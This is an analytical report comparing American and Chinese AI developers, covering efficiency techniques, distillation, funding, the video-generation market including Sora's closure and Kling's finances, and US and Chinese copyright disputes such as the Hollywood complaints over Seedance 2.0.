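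*Sparse attention* reduces the computation needed for long inputs. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2 first scores the earlier tokens, which takes little computation, and then does the full comparison only with the 2,048 that score highest. For an input of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention needs about 8.2 billion comparisons (128,000² ÷ 2). The sparse version needs at most 262 million (128,000 × 2,048), about one thirty-first as many, plus the scoring step. The reduction is greatest in long agent sessions, where Chinese models are furthest behind.

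*Low precision* means storing each weight with fewer bits. Moonshot used 4-bit weights in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025. It has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes of memory.

| Model with 1 trillion weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per weight | 1 byte | half a byte |
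| Memory for all weights | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Chips with 80 GB of memory needed to hold them | 13 | 7 |
| Data read for each token (32 billion active weights) | 32 GB | 16 GB |

Real servers need more than this, because they also store the record of each user's session, and Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The last row matters for speed because chips often spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. Halving the data can therefore almost double the model's writing speed.

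A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit number, and rounding a finished model's weights to 4 bits can make its answers worse. Moonshot therefore rounded the weights during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. This saves compute mainly in serving and in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many attempts, and saves little in pretraining.

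Releasing a model openly also saves compute, because other companies can run it on their own chips. DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, the journalist 张雅琦's summary of an October report by Epoch AI. Chinese companies have also begun to train on domestic chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

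More efficient methods can only partly offset the American advantage in computing power, because American laboratories can adopt the same methods once they are published and apply them to several times as many chips. These methods help Chinese developers most on tasks where extra computing power brings little improvement, such as ordinary chat, where both countries' models already answer most questions well.

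### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large set of questions or tasks, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the American model has to solve a hard problem only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

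This can take little material. In one of the report's projects, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example had 2,000 tokens, the whole set would be about 21 million tokens, little more than a millionth of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

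On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. American officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

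Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its answer. If distillation is the main cause, the American government has a stronger case for restricting access to American models, and Chinese companies deserve less credit for their own research.

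The pattern of leads fits distillation fairly well, since distillation is easiest where a single answer contains most of the skill, as in chat, and harder where the skill lies in hundreds of decisions over a long session. Chinese models are close behind American ones in chat but far behind as agents. A shortage of compute would produce the same pattern, however, so the rankings can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

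Other evidence suggests that distillation is one factor among several. The academic and company papers that Reuters described mostly concern smaller models or particular skills, such as answering in other languages or planning the work of several agents, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese companies train their best models. A model trained only by copying others would struggle to surpass them, but Kimi K3 briefly did so in July. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere.

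Distillation lets a follower skip some of the experiments and failed attempts that the leader went through, which helps explain why a large gap in compute has produced a small gap in chat performance. But according to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

### Money, customers and researchers

Chinese laboratories can now raise large sums. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士's summary of the Rhodium report. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its yearly revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI.

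The large Chinese internet companies have less room to spend. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 billion a year earlier. Five large American companies have turned to debt, raising a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

Paying customers are a bigger American advantage. Rhodium estimated that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). ByteDance led the Chinese companies with about $4 billion, and the seven main Chinese developers together earned $10.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue was well above its compute bill of close to $40 billion a year, so its customers can pay for its chips. Chinese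 developers depend more on investors and on their parent companies' other businesses.

Low prices and open weights reduce Chinese AI companies' revenue. In August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and sold access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twenty days later, 26 other companies were selling the same model on OpenRouter, and Z.ai's share of its use there had fallen from 88% to 22%, according to 张. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Releasing weights reduces the computing power these companies need to serve customers, but it also leaves them less money to buy more.

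Revenue is a cause of the lead and partly a result of it. Businesses pay for the agents that finish the most work, and developers spend that money on compute for the next agents. This cycle probably explains more of Anthropic's position than the American chip supply does, since other American companies have access to the same supply.

The evidence that talent explains the American lead is weaker. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that in 2022 about 47% of the top fifth of AI researchers had taken their first degree in China. About 42% of the top fifth worked in the United States and 28% in China. The American lead therefore owes something to immigration, but China had no shortage of trained people even then. Chinese companies' work on sparse attention and low precision is further evidence of the country's supply of skilled researchers.

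### Why compute matters less in video

Video models are much smaller than the leading language models. MiniMax's H3, the strongest open-weight video model in November, has 33 billion weights. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 has about 27 billion, of which 14 billion are active at each step. Kimi K2, a language model, has about a trillion. At 8 bits per weight, H3 takes 33 GB and fits on one 80 GB chip, while Kimi K2 needs 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Google doesn't publish the size of its video models, so we can't tell from these figures whether American companies use larger ones.

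A smaller model lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which may be one reason so many Chinese companies have strong video models. The number of weights is only a rough guide to how much computing power training takes, however, because a few seconds of video contain far more data than a page of text.

Serving even a small video model usually takes a lot of computing power per request, because most of these models start from random noise and refine the whole clip over a number of steps. Prices reflect this. A minute of video from H3 cost $4.80 in October. The same money buys 480,000 tokens of output from Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about four novels' worth of text.

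Chinese companies have struggled to make money from ordinary users at such costs. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps, including its video generator, had about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for the company's services to developers and businesses, according to 张.

A shortage of chips is therefore more likely to limit how many people can use a Chinese video model than how good the model is. ByteDance faces this problem on the largest scale. Its chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, and the chips serving them can't generate Seedance videos at the same time.

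## Do companies that own video platforms make better video models?

Owning a video platform helps a company sell a video model and pay for it, but the evidence that it makes the model better is weak. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Google each run a large platform and had some of the best models of 2026. Alibaba and MiniMax also had some of the best models without a comparable short-video app, while Meta owns Instagram and did not lead. The other uses a company had for its chips probably explain more, including why OpenAI left the market.

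ByteDance and Kuaishou train on vast libraries of short videos, which rivals can't easily copy because video is harder than text to collect in bulk, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race*. *Why is China's Video AI Industry So Good?* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) describes a second advantage, a "data flywheel" in which people use the models inside the companies' own apps and the companies use the results to improve them. How much either advantage helps depends on how developers train video models.

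### How developers train a video model

Video contains too much data for a model to process pixel by pixel. Five seconds at 24 frames per second and 864 × 480 pixels contain about 149 million numbers, because each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value. Developers therefore train a smaller network to compress clips into a code and rebuild them from it. In *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on its first Seedance model, this network reduces each block of four frames by 16 × 16 pixels from 3,072 numbers to 48. That is one sixty-fourth of the size, so the five-second clip shrinks to about 2.3 million numbers. The compression also limits quality, since the finished video can't be sharper than the network is able to rebuild it.

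The main model then learns to remove noise. In a common version of the method, the developer takes the code of a real clip, *x*, and mixes it with random noise, *ε*, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption, and predicts the difference ε − x. Suppose one number in the code is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting *t* times this prediction from the mixture gives back the original 0.8. Training adjusts the weights to make these predictions more accurate across many clips and noise levels. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the user's request. Seedance 1.0 does this at low resolution, and a second model then sharpens the result.

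Captions teach the video model which words go with which pictures. ByteDance trained a separate model on human-written descriptions, then used it to write a detailed caption for each clip, covering movement, camera work and appearance. Users write much shorter requests, so another model rewrites each request in the style of the training captions. ByteDance built the rewriting model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from its rival Alibaba.

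In the last stage, people judge the model's clips. Developers use the judgements to train *reward models*, which predict what people will prefer, and then adjust the video model to raise the predicted scores. ByteDance also made Seedance 1.0 about ten times faster after training. One Nvidia L20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, generates a five-second clip in 41.4 seconds.

### What a platform can supply

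A video platform's most obvious contribution is footage, but raw uploads need a lot of processing. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance cut long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds and cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles. It removed harmful material and blurred, shaky or nearly motionless clips, kept only the best of each group of near-identical clips, and reduced the share of common subjects. These steps probably remove more from short-video uploads than from films, because many of the uploads carry stickers and text and imitate the same trends.

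A huge supply of video is mainly useful to a developer that filters strictly or wants rare subjects, as a rough calculation shows. Kuaishou's app had 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's results call. If one user in a hundred posted a 30-second video each day, the app would gain about 35,000 hours of footage a day. A training set of 100 million 12-second clips needs about 333,000 hours, or ten days of uploads. If filters kept only 3% of the footage, the same set would take almost a year of uploads. The posting rate, the size of the set and the 3% are assumptions.

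ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether it trains on its users' uploads. The data section of *Seedance 1.0* describes the sources only as "diverse public and licensed repositories" and doesn't give the number of clips or the share that passed the filters. ByteDance's report on the next version, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), goes straight from an introduction to test results. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The Financial Times' account is plausible, but neither Seedance report confirms it.

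Platforms also have titles and hashtags for their videos. These help developers find clips of street dancing, for example, but rarely describe how the camera moves or who stands where. ByteDance had a model write new captions instead, and any company can do the same.

Viewers' reactions are of limited use for improving video models because a viewer may like a clip for its joke, its song or a famous face, while a developer needs to know whether a hand bent the wrong way. ByteDance recruited expert raters from advertising and game production for Seedance 2.0. It also asked evaluators to tell the model's clips from real footage and used their answers to tune the look of the model's videos. A company without a platform could hire the same kinds of people.

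Records from people who generate videos are more valuable, since they show which attempt a user kept and what the user changed before trying again. Kuaishou's Kling had generated more than 200 million videos by July 2025, according to China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). But a company with a popular video generator can collect such records without owning a social network, and MiniMax's apps have millions of users.

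The clearest benefit of a platform is distribution. OpenAI had to persuade people to install a new app, while ByteDance put Seedance 2.0 into CapCut, its video-editing app, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile. Google lets anyone with a Google account make ten free clips a month in its Vids editor, and paying subscribers can export clips directly to YouTube. xAI can offer its generator to more than 500 million users of X, according to RCTV's *The AI Video Landscape* (2026).

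### Testing the claim against seven companies

| Company | Platform | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Douyin, TikTok | First on Arena in May |
| Kuaishou | Kuaishou | Two models in Artificial Analysis's top ten in August, none in Arena's in early September |
| Google | YouTube | First on Arena in the summer and in November |
| Meta | Instagram, Facebook | In Arena's top ten in early September, absent from Artificial Analysis's in August |
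| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | X | Three points behind Alibaba's best model on Arena in early September |
| Alibaba | No comparable short-video app | First on Artificial Analysis in October (text to video with sound) |
| MiniMax | None | First on Artificial Analysis in October (image to video with sound) |

The table doesn't support a strong version of the claim that companies with video platforms make better video models. In August, three companies without a comparable platform (Alibaba, MiniMax and Skywork) made six of the models in Artificial Analysis's top ten, and three platform owners (Google, Kuaishou and ByteDance) made the other four. In June, Alibaba's HappyHorse scored 112 points higher than Kuaishou's best model on the leaderboard for clips with sound, so about two in three voters would choose Alibaba's clip.

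Alibaba is an imperfect counterexample because it owns the streaming site Youku and shopping sites with many product videos. MiniMax is a better one because it is a start-up, yet it made the best open-weight video model of November.

ByteDance's progress is also evidence against the claim. In its tests, evaluators scored the motion in each clip from 1 to 5. Seedance 1.5 averaged 2.39, below the models from Kuaishou, OpenAI and Google, and only 47% of its clips scored at least 3, the threshold for usable motion. Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75, and 98% of its clips met that threshold. ByteDance owned the same apps throughout, so the improvement came from a better design, more compute or better use of its data. ByteDance designed these tests and had an interest in making its new model look good, but its rise to first place on Arena in the spring of 2026 also suggests that the model improved.

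One result in those tests does fit the platform argument. The two best models for motion came from the two owners of short-video apps, with Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 second at 3.10. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.73 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro 2.69. Short-video apps have a lot of dancing and sport, so their owners should do well on movement. But Kuaishou's Kling 2.6 scored 2.72, about the same as Veo 3.1.

Timing and commitment may explain Kuaishou's position as well as its footage does. According to 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026), after OpenAI showed Sora in early 2024 without releasing it, Gai Kun, who now runs Kling, concluded that foreign companies would not have a commercial product soon and pushed his team to launch first. Kling came out that June, and Kuaishou later built a team of more than a thousand people around it.

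Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of a platform from the effects of compute, staff and an early start. A developer could measure the platform's effect by training the same model with and without platform footage, but the companies able to do this have little reason to publish the result.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI had a strong video model but no video platform, so it tried to build one. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the model on 30 September 2025, along with a new app for making and sharing clips. RCTV reports that OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, a month before the app shut down and six months before the paid API for developers did. OpenAI also ended a plan with Disney worth about $1 billion, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026).

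People had already lost interest. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that daily users fell from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000. DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026) reports that downloads fell by 32% in December and another 45% in January, and that only 1% of users were still active after 30 days. The two falls in downloads combine to 63%, close to RCTV's figure of 66% between November and February.

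Estimates of Sora's costs differ widely, and none of them comes from OpenAI.

| Source | Cost of running Sora | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* | $1 million a day | Not given |
| RCTV | $15 million a day at its peak | $2.1 million from app purchases over its lifetime |
| DoNews | $15 million a day on average | $1.4 million from the app |

A fourth account, the columnist Hu Jingjie's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), contradicts itself. In one sentence, it puts Sora's daily running costs at or near tens of millions of dollars and gives a monthly computing bill of more than $10 million.

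The $15 million a day is probably a peak that some writers repeated as an average. With a million daily users, that is $15 per user per day. OpenAI charged developers $30 a minute for Sora 2 Pro, its most expensive version, so $15 would cover three ten-second clips. Average use may have been that high in the first weeks, but probably not after half the users had left.

Sora lost money even on the lowest estimate of its costs, $1 million a day. At that rate, it would have cost about $175 million in the 175 days between its launch and the closure announcement, and RCTV's figure of $2.1 million in app purchases would have covered 1.2% of that. The true share was somewhat higher, because app purchases exclude what developers paid for access and any ChatGPT subscriptions people bought to use Sora.

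Accounts of why OpenAI closed Sora all involve moving its chips to other work. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that the chips went to coding and business products, while RCTV reports that the official reason was to work on simulating the world for robotics. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of OpenAI's cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity.

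The same article started the recent talk of a restart when it reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up wants to turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. According to 杨, the two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. A month earlier, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had reported that the start-up planned to train its own models. Hu's article of 3 November says OpenAI appears to be about to restart Sora but reports nothing newer than the October talks. If the deal goes through, Sora would return under another company, and OpenAI could keep its chips on other work.

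### Comparative advantage

Economists explain such a decision with the idea of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than its rivals do. Even a producer that is better than its rivals at everything can do best by leaving some products to them.

Suppose two laboratories each have 100 chip-hours to sell, and customers pay the following amounts for what a chip produces in an hour. The numbers are invented because companies don't publish revenue per chip-hour.

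| | Coding | Video | Coding revenue given up for each $1 of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | $12 | $6 | $2.00 |
| Laboratory B | $3 | $4 | $0.75 |

If both split their chips evenly, A earns $900 and B earns $350, for a total of $1,250. If A sells only coding and B only video, A earns $1,200 and B earns $400, for a total of $1,600. Laboratory A makes more money from video than B does with the same chips, but it should still leave video to B because every hour of video costs it $12 in lost coding sales.

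The argument depends on chips being scarce. If A could rent as many chips as it wanted for $2 an hour, it would sell video too, since video earns $6 an hour. The argument also depends on strong demand for coding. If A's first 80 chip-hours satisfied its best coding customers and the next ones would pay only $5 an hour, A should use the last 20 hours for video.

OpenAI resembles Laboratory A. It had large revenues from its other products and almost none from Sora. Chinese companies have fewer chips than OpenAI, but they give up less by staying in video because they earn much less from code. Alibaba, for example, charges about a ninth as much as Anthropic for the output of its best coding model. Kling has no coding business, so it gives up no coding revenue when it uses its chips for video.

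Comparative advantage also fits the American companies that stayed in the video market. Google is among the five largest owners of AI compute, so it has less need to choose between uses for it. SpaceXAI owns the world's largest AI data centre but had no model in Arena's chat top ten in late November, so its chips had less valuable alternative uses than OpenAI's. The Chinese broker GF Securities, quoted by DoNews, also sees foreign companies moving resources from video to code, although one of its examples is a slowdown at Google, which had announced Gemini Omni Flash in May. Comparative advantage helps explain which companies stay in the market, but not which will have the best model.

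Chinese video companies are also short of chips, and ByteDance has raised some prices in response. The day after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, ByteDance's video app Jimeng raised the price of a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120, according to Hu. In April it added a fast lane at 210 credits. The Financial Times reported long waits for Seedance 2.0 and said ByteDance had asked some American business customers to commit about $2 million in advance. ByteDance has also released a smaller model, priced at about 0.5 yuan (7 cents) per second, for companies that need cheap clips in bulk.

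### Kling and Seedance as businesses

Kling's revenue grew quickly until spring 2026 and then seems to have stopped growing. The table combines figures from 界面新闻 for 2025 and early 2026 with second-quarter figures from 李 (2026), *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*. The third-quarter figure is a brokers' forecast from DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

| Period | Revenue (yuan) | Average per month (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
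| 2025 | About 1.1 billion | 92 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 650 million | 217 million |
| March 2026 | Yearly rate of nearly $500 million | About 280 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 850 million | About 280 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 (forecast) | About 850 million | About 280 million |

Kling's second-quarter sales were 31% above the first quarter's, but they only matched the rate it had already reached in March. Kuaishou opened Kling 4.0 to all users in October, and 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that sales rose afterwards, so the fourth quarter may be better.

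Seedance is larger. According to DoNews, Orient Securities, another Chinese broker, estimated its May 2026 revenue at more than 1 billion yuan, about three and a half times Kling's monthly average. At that rate, Seedance would bring in over $1.7 billion a year, roughly two-fifths of the $4 billion that Rhodium estimated for all of ByteDance's AI revenue. ByteDance isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish these figures, so they are less certain than Kuaishou's.

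About 70% of Kling's revenue comes from outside China, according to DoNews, so most of it doesn't come from users of Kuaishou's main Chinese app. This weakens the argument that the platform created the business. Kling's main customers are professional creators, who pay for subscriptions, and companies, which pay per use. It had nearly 50,000 business customers in June.

Investors still value Kling very highly. The share sale that closed on 30 October raised 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) and valued Kling at about $18 billion, around 36 times its annualized revenue and slightly above OpenAI's multiple of 34. Wei Linhua noted in DoNews that Kling's valuation was higher than Kuaishou's own market value. Kuaishou kept about two-thirds of the shares. Alibaba, which makes rival models, bought 1.4%, and Tencent and Baidu bought smaller stakes. The investors also included state funds and entertainment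 companies (Jiang, 2026, *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*).

The valuation is weaker evidence of Kling's worth than it looks, because investors can demand their money back with 8% simple interest a year if Kling doesn't list on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031. After five years, the repayment would be about 27.7 billion yuan. An investor with this right can accept a higher price than one who would lose everything if the company failed.

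Kling lost about 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, or 1.7 yuan for each yuan of revenue, and doesn't expect to break even in any quarter until the end of 2028, according to Hu. Several senior researchers have also left, including the engineer who laid its technical foundations. If skilled staff matter more than footage, rivals can gain part of Kling's advantage by hiring its researchers.

### Microdramas and advertising

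Much of the Chinese demand for video models comes from *microdramas*, serials with very short episodes made for phones. AI makes them much cheaper to produce, since studios can generate scenes instead of filming them. DoNews reports that nearly 95% of the microdrama industry uses Seedance. On Kuaishou, the number of dramas people watched on an average day rose by more than 350% between January and September 2026, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026).

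Microdramas give platform owners a second way to earn from video models. Producers pay platforms to promote their series, so Kuaishou profits from a popular drama even if the studio made it with Seedance. The industry that includes microdramas more than doubled its advertising spending on Kuaishou in a year. A company such as OpenAI, which sold only the tool, had no such income.

Advertisers need many clips and can accept less than cinema quality. The head of Firework, which provides video for shopping sites, told the Financial Times that one retailer had asked for 100,000 product videos. If each ran ten seconds, the order would cost about $80,000, or 80 cents per video, at the $4.80 a minute that MiniMax charged for H3 in October, not counting failed attempts.

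So far this demand hasn't made up for Kuaishou's other problems. Its total revenue fell by 11% in the third quarter, and its advertising revenue also fell by 11% despite the microdramas. It made a net loss of 960 million yuan, and its shares fell by 11% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Spending on research and development rose by 42%.

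Kuaishou plans to invest 26 billion yuan in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Most of the money is for computing power for Kling and its other large models. The company made most of this year's investment in the first half and now intends to rent more of the chips Kling needs. ByteDance plans to invest more than 200 billion yuan across the company, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou.

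## How do copyright and content rules shape who leads?

Copyright law has had a clearer effect on where Chinese companies sell their video models than on how good the models are. On paper, Chinese law on training data is no looser than American law. But Chinese courts have awarded tiny damages in the best-known AI cases, while American studios can claim large sums in US courts, so a company that uses protected films risks far more in the United States. China's rules on political content also burden its developers, mainly those that make chatbots.

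### American law on training data

Developers copy training material many times while they prepare it and train a model. American law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The section doesn't mention AI, so judges have to work out how it applies.

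In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic, which had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training on the books was fair use because it was highly "transformative", meaning that it used them for a very different purpose. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

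Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors had not presented enough evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims over pirated books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That overstates the settlement's reach, because the payment was for pirated copies and Alsup had already ruled that training itself was fair use. The sum equals about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 but about nine times Kling's 2025 revenue, so a similar bill would be far more dangerous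 for a company that sells only video.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

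Lawyers disagree about how far the *Thomson Reuters* ruling reaches. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies such as OpenAI should be concerned. Mills reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. If other courts agree, studios could cite deals such as the one Disney planned with OpenAI as evidence of a market for video licences.

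The narrower reading is safer. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), ROSS's tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, and the judges distinguished it from generative AI. The Third Circuit also covers only Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while authors, publishers and studios have filed most of the large AI suits in California and New York. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong even about the headnotes, because copyright should not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

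### Why video models are more exposed

Film studios allege that image and video generators give users copies of their work, a claim that the authors who sued Anthropic did not make about Claude and their books. A user can ask for Superman and get a recognisable Superman, which may infringe copyright and suggests that the training data included pictures of him. The Next Web noted that it is harder to hide what a video model was trained on than what a chatbot was trained on.

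Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American maker of image generators, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Midjourney has tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios answer that the ruling doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

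The same three studio groups sued MiniMax in September 2025 over its video generator Hailuo. Hollywood has now used the same law against an American company and a Chinese one. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, so damages for 500 works could reach $75 million.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots and video generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 7 requires developers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property. Article 24 of China's Copyright Law lists specific exceptions, which don't include training a commercial model, whereas Section 107 of the US Copyright Act sets an open-ended test for fair use. A Chinese developer that trains on films without permission therefore has a weaker written defence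 than an American developer does.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a company's image service had infringed copyright by generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the company to filter requests for such pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). It refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had used another firm's model and had not trained it.

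Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for 30,000 yuan in damages because its users had made and shared small add-ons that taught an image model to draw Ultraman. The judges were stricter about the pictures a model produces than about how it was trained.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fair use may apply, and judges decide case by case | Data must come from lawful sources, and no general fair-use test exists |
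| Characters in the output | Up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement | 10,000 and 30,000 yuan in the two Ultraman cases |
| Release to the public | No federal duty to register a model's content controls | Security assessment, registration and labels |

The small awards reflect the courts' practice more than the statute, which allows damages of up to 5 million yuan when neither losses nor profits can be calculated. Chinese rights holders sue AI developers, but for small sums. In January 2025, for example, the streaming company iQiyi sued MiniMax in Shanghai for about 100,000 yuan over MiniMax's use of its material.

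Since September 2025, Chinese law has also required companies to label AI-generated material. A video needs a visible notice at the start and a hidden mark in the file's data. Platforms must check uploads for such marks and warn viewers.

### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop soon had more than 1.2 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt 'Infringing Activity' After Viral AI Video*. The clip used the actors' likenesses without permission. Other users made new endings for *Game of Thrones* and a fight between Superman and the Marvel villain Thanos. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, accused ByteDance of disregarding "basic principles of consent", as Variety India's *Seedance 2.0 Gets Called Out by SAG-AFTRA* reported.

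Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent one too, giving ByteDance a week to confirm in writing what it had done. It was the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

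ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use by its users. Davies reports in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* that the MPA rejected the idea that users were to blame. In a letter, it accused ByteDance of training on the studios' films without consent, releasing the service without guardrails, and reproducing and distributing protected material. A filter can address only part of that complaint, because it can stop a model from showing a character but can't undo its training on the films.

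ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, for business customers and as a consumer app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. On 14 March The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that ByteDance had put the launch on hold. Reuters could not immediately confirm this, but three days later Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) reported the suspension from its own sources.

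The pause was short. CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, first offered the model to some paying users in seven countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to its *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). It added markets in Africa, the Middle East and Europe in late March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April, 54 days after the Chinese launch.

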